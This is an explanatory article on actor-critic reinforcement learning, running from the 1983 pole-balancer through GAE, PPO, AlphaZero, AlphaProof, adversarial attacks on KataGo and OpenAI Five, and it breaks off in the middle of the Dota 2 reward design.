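# Actor-critic reinforcement learning in games, robots and chat models

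## How an actor and a critic learn together

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses the actions and the critic predicts how much reward is still to come. The system judges each action by whether it leads to more reward than the critic predicted. Engineers have used versions of this method to train programs that play board and video games, robots that walk and handle objects, and chat models.

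The vocabulary takes some getting used to, and a toy problem from 1983 is still the easiest place to pick it up.

### The pole-balancer

In *Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) trained a small learning system to keep a pole upright in a computer simulation. The pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a short track. The system must always push the cart left or right with a fixed force, so the pole never stays still for long.

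The state is the situation at a given moment. Here it consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the speed at which that angle is changing. Each push is an action. In Anderson (1987), *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, the reward is 0 at every step until the pole tips more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre of the track. The reward is then −1, and the attempt ends. A rollout is one complete attempt (called a "trial" in older papers), and the policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state.

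A signal like this makes it hard for the system to work out which actions caused a failure. The pole falls after a long run of pushes, and the last few may have been sensible attempts to correct for an earlier bad one. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Barto and his co-authors used two simple "neuronlike" elements. The actor, called the associative search element, received the current state and learned which way to push. The critic, called the adaptive critic element, received the state and the failure signal and learned to predict failure. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto ran the same learning system in *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985). It used a grid to divide the four state variables into 162 regions and learned an action for each region.

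At every step, the critic computed a new signal for the actor by adding its prediction for the new state to the failure signal and subtracting its prediction for the old state. For example, suppose the critic predicts −0.6 for the current region, the actor pushes left, and the cart lands in a region with a prediction of −0.3. Nothing has fallen over, so the failure signal is 0 and the actor receives +0.3, ignoring any discount for delay. Pushing left in the first region becomes more likely. If the new prediction had been −0.9, the actor would have received −0.3 and pushing left there would have become less likely.

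If the critic already predicted −0.9 just before the pole fell, the signal for the last push is −1 minus −0.9, or −0.1. The last push gets only a small penalty because the pushes that led to the predicted fall have already been penalized. The same signal also corrects the critic, by moving its prediction for the earlier state towards what came next. Over many falls, low predictions spread backwards from the fall to the states that tend to precede it.

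The 1983 system balanced the pole for more than 60,000 time steps before it finished its hundredth trial. In later runs by Selfridge and colleagues, it typically needed about 70 trials to learn to balance the pole for 10,000 steps, or about 3.3 minutes of simulated time.

Part of this success came from the grid of regions. When Anderson replaced it with the four raw numbers, suitably scaled, a one-layer network averaged about 16 steps per trial, barely more than the 12 from random pushing. A two-layer network reached an average of about 120,000 steps per trial after roughly 8,000 failures. Anderson argued that the critic has the harder task. A linear rule is enough to choose the push, but a useful evaluation of states has to be nonlinear, because the pole can fall to either side of upright.

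### What the critic predicts, and how it learns

The general version replaces carts and poles with a Markov decision process. In the notation of Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, an agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The return from step t is the total reward from there on:

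$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 they count in full.

Two kinds of prediction follow. The value V(s) is the average return from state s if the current policy stays in charge. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Subtract one from the other and the result is the advantage:

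$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

A positive advantage means the action is better than what the policy does on average in that state. All three quantities depend on the policy. The same tilt of the pole has a higher value under a skilled controller than under a clumsy one, so the critic's estimates go out of date as the actor improves, and the critic has to keep learning.

Nobody gives the critic the true values to copy. It has to make do with targets built from experience, and the usual recipe is to reduce the squared error

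$$L(\phi) = \left(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat V_t\right)^2$$

where φ stands for the critic's adjustable numbers and $\hat V_t$ is the target. The obvious target is the return that actually followed. It is honest but slow, because the critic has to wait for the end of the rollout, and in a task with no end it would wait forever. Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, explain the shortcut. The critic can observe a few rewards, stop, and fill in the missing remainder with its own prediction for the state it has reached. This is bootstrapping. With a single observed reward, the target is r<sub>t</sub> + γV(s<sub>t+1</sub>), and the gap between that target and the current prediction is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

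$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is a modern form of the signal used in the pole-balancer. The earliest use of the idea known to Barto, Sutton and Watkins was in Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program.

A prediction can be learned from another prediction because the target always contains at least one piece of real data that the old prediction lacked. Barto, Sutton and Watkins cite a proof by Watkins that the expected value of such a target is a better estimate than the prediction it replaces. They add, with some surprise, that the target is often a better estimate of the expected return than the observed return.

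### The policy gradient

The actor in the pole-balancer was tiny, but modern actors are neural networks with thousands to billions of parameters, written together as θ. Training adjusts all of them at once along the policy gradient, a direction that raises the expected return.

Write τ for a rollout, P<sub>θ</sub>(τ) for its probability under the current policy, and R(τ) for its return. The expected return is a sum over every possible rollout:

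$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Only the probabilities depend on θ. The derivative of a logarithm gives the identity ∇P = P ∇log P, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\right]$$

The log-derivative trick rewrites the gradient as an average over the policy's rollouts. Summing over all possible rollouts is infeasible, but we can estimate the average by running the policy a few times.

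The probability of a rollout is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the world's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms that describe the world do not contain θ, so they drop out of the gradient. The system can therefore improve its policy without a model of how carts and poles move. An action also cannot affect earlier rewards, so the update for each action needs only the return from that step onwards.

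$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\;G_t\right]$$

In words: for each action taken, find the change in parameters that would make it more likely, and scale that change by the return that followed. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. (With a discount below 1, the formula is an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted total.)

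REINFORCE has no critic, and its gradient estimates are correct on average but very noisy. For example, suppose a policy picks between actions A and B with equal probability, A always returns 101 and B always returns 100. Let θ be a single parameter that raises the probability of A as it increases, and suppose the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A rollout with A then gives an update of +50.5, and a rollout with B gives −50. The average is +0.25, which is the true gradient, but estimating it accurately takes an enormous number of samples because the individual updates vary so much.

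Subtracting 100.5 from every return gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for A and −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 for B. The average is unchanged, and the noise is gone because the two results are now equal.

The number subtracted is a baseline, and the average stays put for any baseline b(s) that does not depend on the action chosen. The extra term it adds to the update averages to

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

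Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state doesn't change the expected policy gradient, because the probabilities of all the actions sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove a slightly more general version, in which the baseline may depend on anything that happened before the action.

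The natural baseline is V(s), the expected return from state s. Subtracting it makes the advantage the weight on each action, and Schulman, Moritz and colleagues note that this choice gives almost the lowest possible variance. The true advantage is unknown, so a critic estimates it.

Because the actor and the critic each adjust to the other, they could easily keep changing without settling, but convergence has been proved in some cases. In 1999 Richard Sutton, David McAllester, Satinder Singh and Yishay Mansour proved that policy-gradient learning with a suitably matched critic converges to a locally optimal policy. In *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Vijay Konda and John Tsitsiklis analysed the convergence of systems in which a linear critic learns by TD on a faster time scale than the actor, so that it can keep up. Neither result covers the large neural-network critics now in use, for which the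 evidence is mostly experimental.

### From TD errors to advantages

A system with a critic can estimate the advantage of an action in several ways, which differ in how much they rely on the critic. It can use the TD error alone, which relies on one real reward and the critic's estimate of the next state's value. It can collect real rewards for more steps, such as two or ten, before using the critic's estimate. Or it can wait until the rollout ends and subtract V(s) from the actual return.

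Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) blends all of these. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues take a weighted average of the one-step, two-step, three-step and longer estimates, with weights that shrink by a factor λ each time. The algebra collapses to a sum of TD errors:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Take a rollout of three steps with γ = 1. The critic's values for the three states are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. The only reward is 1, and it arrives after the third action, when the rollout ends and there is nothing left to predict. The TD errors are

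- step 1: 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3
- step 2: 0 + 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4
- step 3: 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6

For the second action, λ = 0 gives an estimate of −0.4. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1. With λ = 1, it is −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, which equals the final return of 1 minus the critic's prediction of 0.8.

| Action | Critic's value before it | TD error | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
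|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

So the same action in the same rollout becomes less likely under one setting and more likely under another. Which change is right depends on whether the critic's estimates are accurate.

Suppose the critic's value of 0.4 for the third state is accurate, meaning that 40% of rollouts from there end with a reward of 1 and the rest end with 0. Then the second action really did halve the chance of a reward, and the good ending was luck. At λ = 0, the estimate for that action is always −0.4. At λ = 1, it is 0.2 if the rollout ends with a reward of 1 and −0.8 if it ends with 0. The λ = 1 estimates also average −0.4 across many rollouts, but the estimate from a single rollout can have the wrong sign. This variation is called variance, and it averages out with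 more data.

Now suppose the critic is wrong about the third state, and 90% of rollouts from there succeed. If the 0.8 is correct, the second action was a good one, with a true advantage of 0.1. At λ = 1 the estimates are still 0.2 and −0.8, but they now average 0.1, the true advantage. At λ = 0 the estimate is still −0.4. This error is bias, and more rollouts reduce it only if they also improve the critic. An error in the 0.8 would do less harm, because that value is only a baseline for the second action and its effect on the policy gradient averages out.

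Bootstrapping reduces variance but adds bias. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider bias the more dangerous problem, because a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. Discounting also reduces variance and can add bias. If the real goal is the undiscounted total reward, a γ below 1 introduces bias even with a perfect critic, whereas a λ below 1 does so only if the critic is inaccurate.

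In their experiments, the best λ was usually close to 1, but not 1 itself. On the cart and pole, with the physical parameters of 1983 and results averaged over 21 random seeds, λ between 0.92 and 0.99 worked best. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99. After 1,000 rounds of training, equal to 5.8 days of simulated time, the robot had a fast and stable gait. When the robot had to get up off the floor, having a critic always helped, but λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well. Relying on the critic after a single step, at λ = 0, gave what the team called excessive bias and poor performance.

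The order of the updates also matters. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues update the actor first, using advantages from the old critic, and then refit the critic. If the critic were refit first, in the extreme case it would memorise the latest batch, every TD error would be zero, and the actor would have nothing to learn from.

### PPO and the clipped objective

Even with good advantage estimates, the algorithm still needs a suitable step size. A policy gradient is valid for the policy that produced the data, so the data become slightly stale as soon as the parameters change. Taking one small step and then discarding the batch is cautious but wasteful. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that taking many steps on the same batch with the plain policy gradient often leads to "destructively large policy updates".

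Their remedy, proximal policy optimization or PPO, starts from the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that collected the data:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The actor then maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\,\hat A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

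where the clip function cuts the ratio off at 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2.

Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.10, and the action's advantage turned out to be positive. Training can raise the objective by making the action more likely, but only up to a probability of 0.12. Above that, the clipped term is constant and the gradient for this sample is zero. If the advantage is negative, training makes the action less likely, and the gradient becomes zero below 0.08. The minimum in the formula lets training correct a change in the wrong direction. If a good action's probability has fallen to 0.07, for example, the unclipped term is smaller than the clipped one, so the gradient is not zero and training can push the probability back up.

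Clipping keeps a single batch of noisy advantages from moving the policy far from where it was by removing the incentive to go further. A ratio can still pass the limit, because all actions share the same parameters and updates for other samples can move it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, a firm limit on how far each update may move the policy. TRPO, an earlier method of Schulman's, enforces such a limit with more complex mathematics.

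Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested how much clipping mattered on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each and a million time steps of training. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same method with no clipping or other restraint on the policy averaged −0.39. One task, a running figure called HalfCheetah, pulled that average below zero, so it overstates how badly the method did on the other six. Replacing clipping with a penalty for moving away from the old policy gave scores between 0.62 and 0.74, so having either restraint made more difference than which one was used.

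"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared PPO with two other actor-critic methods on 49 Atari games. PPO did best on 30 games when measured by average reward over the whole of training, but on only 19 when measured by the last 100 episodes. ACER, one of the other two methods, did best on 28 by that second measure. PPO was appealing because it learned quickly and was simple to implement.

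Each round of PPO starts by running several copies of the current policy in parallel for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then uses the rewards and the critic's value estimates to compute advantages, usually with GAE. It makes several passes over the batch in small portions, updating the actor with the clipped objective and training the critic to reduce its squared error. If the actor and critic share one network, the algorithm optimizes a weighted sum of their objectives, often with a small bonus for keeping the policy varied. The updated policy then collects the next batch.

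The clipped objective uses an advantage for each action, and any reasonable estimate will do. It has no term for the critic. GRPO, a later method for language models, keeps the clipping but drops the critic, and estimates advantages by comparing several answers to the same prompt.

### Where the data come from, and what the critic judges

On-policy methods learn from data that the current policy has just produced. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) ranks PPO among the most popular of these methods. PPO is not strictly on-policy, because the policy has already changed by the second pass over a batch. Off-policy methods can also learn from data produced by older versions of the policy or by different policies. They can store experience and use it many times, which helps a lot when every rollout takes a real robot several minutes. However, they have to learn from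 data that includes many actions the current policy would no longer take.

The other choice is between a V critic and a Q critic. A V critic estimates the value of states, so it can rate an action only after the result is known. A Q critic also takes the action as an input, so it can compare actions that haven't been tried, which suits stored data and continuous motor commands. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues preferred V because it has a smaller input and is easier to learn, and because it lets λ adjust how much the learning relies on the critic's estimates or on actual outcomes. They expected a Q critic to suffer from the same bias that had spoiled their results at λ = 0, but did not test this. They acknowledged that other groups had already made Q critics work on smaller control problems with careful tuning.

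## Board games: AlphaZero and a critic used during play

Before each move, the board-game programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, search ahead and use their critic to score the positions the search reaches. A policy trained with PPO, by contrast, no longer needs its critic once training is over.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. One game is one rollout. The only reward is the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it may come 200 moves after the mistake that decided the game.

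The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 relied on human games. Its policy network first learned to copy expert moves and then improved by policy gradient, and a separate value network learned to predict who would win when the policy network played itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero in 2017, which used neither human games nor policy gradient and started from random play, knowing only the rules.

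### From a position to a move

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network with a shared body and two heads, which played better in the team's tests than two separate networks. The input is the current board position and the last few before it. The first head is the actor, which outputs **p**, a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second head is a V critic, which outputs v, a number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win) for the player about to move.

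The program could simply play the most probable move. Instead it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the branches already in the tree. At every position it takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

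N(s, a) counts how many earlier simulations took move a from position s. P(s, a) is the actor's probability for that move. Q(s, a) is the average of the critic's values for the positions that simulations reached through that move, so the program gets an action value without training a Q critic. The constant c<sub>puct</sub> sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search stores the probabilities on the new branches and uses the value to update the averages along the path that led there. At first the actor's probabilities largely determine where the search goes. As visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and the averages of the critic's values become the main influence.

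### Six simulations by hand

Suppose there are three legal moves, A, B and C, and the actor gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In this example, c<sub>puct</sub> is 1, Q is 0 for a move with no visits, and all values are from the point of view of the player choosing now. On the first simulation every score is 0, and we break the tie in favor of the most probable move, A.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken | Critic's value at the new position |
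|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.17 | B | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | B | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.22 | A | 0.0 |

The actor gives move A the highest probability, but the critic scores it low, so the search switches to B. From the third simulation on, the search follows B into the opponent's replies, and B's average value settles at 0.25. By the sixth simulation, B has had four visits and its exploration bonus has shrunk, so the search tries A again.

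The final counts are 2, 4 and 0. Dividing by the total gives the search probabilities **π** = (0.33, 0.67, 0), which put B well ahead of A. The real program ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it drew its move at random in proportion to the counts, for variety. After that, it played the most visited move. It mixed random noise into the actor's probabilities at the current position so that the search might try any move.

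### What the network learns from a finished game

The program plays both sides until the game ends. It stores each position with the search probabilities **π** and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then reduces a single combined loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the critic's value towards the result, and the second moves the actor's probabilities towards those of the search. The third discourages large parameters, to limit overfitting.

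In the earlier example, if the critic had given the starting position a value of 0.1 and the program had played B and lost, REINFORCE with a baseline would weight B by −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 and make it less likely. AlphaGo Zero would make B *more* likely, because the search preferred it. Losing the game changes only the critic's target. If positions like this one keep ending in defeat, their values will fall, later searches will visit B less often, and the actor will learn to match the lower visit counts.

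The critic's target for every position is the actual result of the game, with no bootstrapping. Because the search chose the moves in those games, the critic learns the value of a position for the actor and search together, which play much better than the actor alone.

Unlike a policy gradient, tree search has to compute the position each move leads to, so AlphaGo Zero needs the exact rules. The search also produces a target for the actor that is stored with each position, so training can reuse games from older versions of the network without PPO's probability ratio. AlphaGo Zero drew its batches from the latest 500,000 games.

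### How well it worked

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. The resulting program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After a second run of 40 days with a larger network, Silver and colleagues measured how much looking ahead improved the program's play, using Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The full program rated 5,185, compared with 3,055 when it played the actor's most probable move without searching. The search and the critic together account for this gap of more than 2,000 points, since neither adds much here without the other.

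AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. The critic now predicted an expected result, counting a draw as 0, and the encoding of the board and moves was adapted to each game's rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a chess actor that spreads its probability over 4,672 possible moves, with the probability of illegal moves set to zero. Each search in training used 800 simulations, and the chess training run took 44 million games.

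Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the final AlphaZero results in *Science* in December 2018, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They trained a separate network for each game with almost identical settings. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and lost 6. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The same design learned all three games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

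AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side always plays its best move. A wildly wrong score for one position can therefore pass up the search tree and determine the move. AlphaZero instead averages the scores of many positions, and Silver and colleagues argued in 2017 that this tends to cancel out the errors of a neural-network critic.

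### Actor-critic or policy iteration?

AlphaZero is an actor-critic system if the term is defined by a system's parts. It has an actor that proposes moves and a critic that predicts the return, and the critic's predictions affect what the actor learns. But its learning rule uses no advantage, TD error or policy gradient. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as approximate policy iteration, an older scheme that alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and using those estimates to improve it. Here the search produces the better policy, the finished games evaluate it, and training stores both results in the network.

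The two updates are easy to compare. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each action, and training moves those scores. For an action with probability p(a), the policy gradient changes the score on average in proportion to

$$p(a)\,A(a)$$

while AlphaZero's loss changes it in proportion to

$$\pi(a) - p(a)$$

In the worked example, the second expression gives −0.27 for A, +0.37 for B and −0.10 for C. A policy gradient stops when no available action has an advantage over the rest, while AlphaZero's update stops when the search no longer changes the network's move probabilities.

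The critic's values reach the actor through the advantage in a conventional actor-critic method and through the search's visit counts in AlphaZero. Both methods also alternate between evaluating the policy and improving it, though the conventional method does so in smaller steps. "Actor-critic" is a fair description of AlphaZero's parts, but it is misleading about how the actor learns, because AlphaZero's actor imitates a search.

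### AlphaProof: proof steps in place of moves

The same design works outside board games if a program can check the result of every action. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. The state is the list of facts available and goals still to prove. An action is a tactic, a short text command that advances the proof. Every tactic receives a reward of −1, so the return from a state is minus the number of steps left, and shorter proofs have higher returns.

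The network is a 3-billion-parameter language model with a value head. Given the current state, it writes several candidate tactics and estimates the return. The search uses almost the same selection rule as AlphaZero, with the predicted value V converted into

$$Q = \gamma^{-V-1}$$

If one step remains, V is −1 and Q is 1. If five steps remain and γ is 0.9, Q is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals that all need proofs. Such a state has the value of its longest branch, and the search prioritizes the subgoal that looks hardest.

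AlphaProof departs from AlphaZero in what the actor copies. It learns from the tactics in completed proofs and disproofs, not from visit counts, and the training process discards failed attempts. The critic learns from the same filtered data, so its training examples come from states where a proof exists and was found. It learns how long a proof is likely to be, with no direct examples of a dead end. (Hubert and colleagues also use the word "actors" for the worker processes that run the searches, which has nothing to do with the actor in actor-critic.)

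AlphaProof could not start from random play, so the team first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. A second language model translated about a million ordinary problems into 80 million Lean statements for practice. Some translations were wrong, but a false statement is still useful because the system can try to disprove it. The main reinforcement-learning run took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and producing the problems took roughly 100,000 more.

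For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training at test time. A language model generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, and AlphaProof runs its learning loop on them. Hubert and colleagues tested how extra computation affected its performance on 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

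| Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, after experts had translated them into Lean. Each took two to three days of test-time training. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was at silver-medal level, one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems. Combinatorics was also its weakest subject on past IMO problems, where it solved 20.3%, compared with 75.7% in number theory.

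### KataGo and the circular group

Lean rejects an invalid proof even if the critic rated it highly, but a Go program has no such check in the middle of a game. If the critic misjudges a kind of position, the search may choose moves that lead to it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such positions in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an adversary by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not read its parameters. It began with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning.

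The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. These wins are poor evidence about the critic, because the mistake came from the actor's move probabilities with no search to correct them. A hard-coded restriction on passing stopped the attack completely.

The team then trained a second adversary against the restricted program. It leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of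 50 games.

For most of each of these games, KataGo's value head typically put its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Averaging estimates across positions did not correct the search, plausibly because errors cancel only when they point in different directions. If the network misjudges the ring itself, it makes the same error in every position that contains the ring.

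The weakness extends beyond one network and one odd sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. Other players have used it against several other strong programs.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, confirmed both attacks and from December 2022 started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from ring positions. This was enough for KataGo to beat the existing adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the updated program searching 4,096 positions per move. They thought giving KataGo much more training of this kind might still make an attack require too much computation to find.

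Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that hope on later versions of KataGo that had received more than twice as much of the special training. They also tried nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. Wu had suggested, as a third possibility, that KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, might have learned a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. So the team trained a new Go program around a vision transformer, a network that isn't limited to local patches, and attacked it too.

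| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Unneeded gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences stopped known attacks with little compute and made new ones harder to find. More search also usually lowered the attacker's win rate. One attack on the program from the nine-round defence won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. However, none of the defences removed the weakness. The transformer result is evidence against Wu's explanation, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

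Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strengths and blind spots is unlikely to build these rings or learn to attack them, so the critic may get few results that would correct its estimate. Such games made up 18% of the training data in the nine-round defence, but the program still lost to rings of a slightly different shape, a difference that hardly matters to a human player. Tseng and colleagues propose training against a much larger variety of attacks, or letting the program keep learning while an opponent tries to exploit it.

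## OpenAI Five and a robot hand: one training system for two tasks

AlphaZero can search ahead because a program can work out exactly where each move leads. Predicting outcomes this exactly is impractical in a fast video game with most of the map hidden, or for a robot hand holding a slippery block. In 2018 OpenAI used actor-critic learning without search on both problems. It trained OpenAI Five, a team of five computer players for the game Dota 2, and a controller for a robot hand. The controller learned to turn a block in 2018 and to manipulate a Rubik's cube in 2019.

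Both projects used PPO, with advantages from GAE, on a distributed training system called Rapid. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) report that they used OpenAI Five's implementation of PPO "without any modifications". This was an unusually direct transfer between domains, but it covered only the learning method and its code. The hand used nothing learned from Dota 2, and the engineers designed new networks, inputs, actions and rewards for it.

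### Dota 2 as a learning problem

Two teams of five play Dota 2 on a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the opposing base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Games last about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, or roughly 20,000 steps per game, compared with about 150 moves in Go.

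At every step, each hero's network receives about 16,000 numbers from the game's programming interface, not from pixels. They include the position and health of nearby units and the time until a spell is ready again. A human player could find out roughly the same information, but would have to click through menus to see it all. The actor picks a main action, such as moving or attacking, and then details such as the target. At an average step, it has 8,000 to 80,000 combinations to choose from, depending on the hero.

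OpenAI Five played only part of the game. It supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules controlled item purchases and the courier that delivers the items.

Because so much of the map is hidden, the system needs a memory. It uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. The LSTM has 4,096 units and accounts for 84% of the system's about 159 million parameters. Five copies of the network with identical parameters control the five heroes, each with its own memory. The actor and the critic are two sets of outputs from the same LSTM. As in AlphaGo Zero, these two heads share a body, and both training objectives adjust it.

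### Rewards for five players

If the system were rewarded only for winning, it would have to work out which of 20,000 steps mattered. Berner and colleagues added rewards for things that human players generally consider good. Destroying one of the enemy's barracks earns 6 points, slightly more than the 5 for winning the game. Each unit of gold earns 0.006, and a hero loses 1 point for dying.

They then adjusted these numbers in three ways. They subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that one side's gain is always the other's loss. They shrank every reward except the one for winning or losing by a factor of 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so powerful that the late game would otherwise dominate training. They also shared rewards within the team:

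$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

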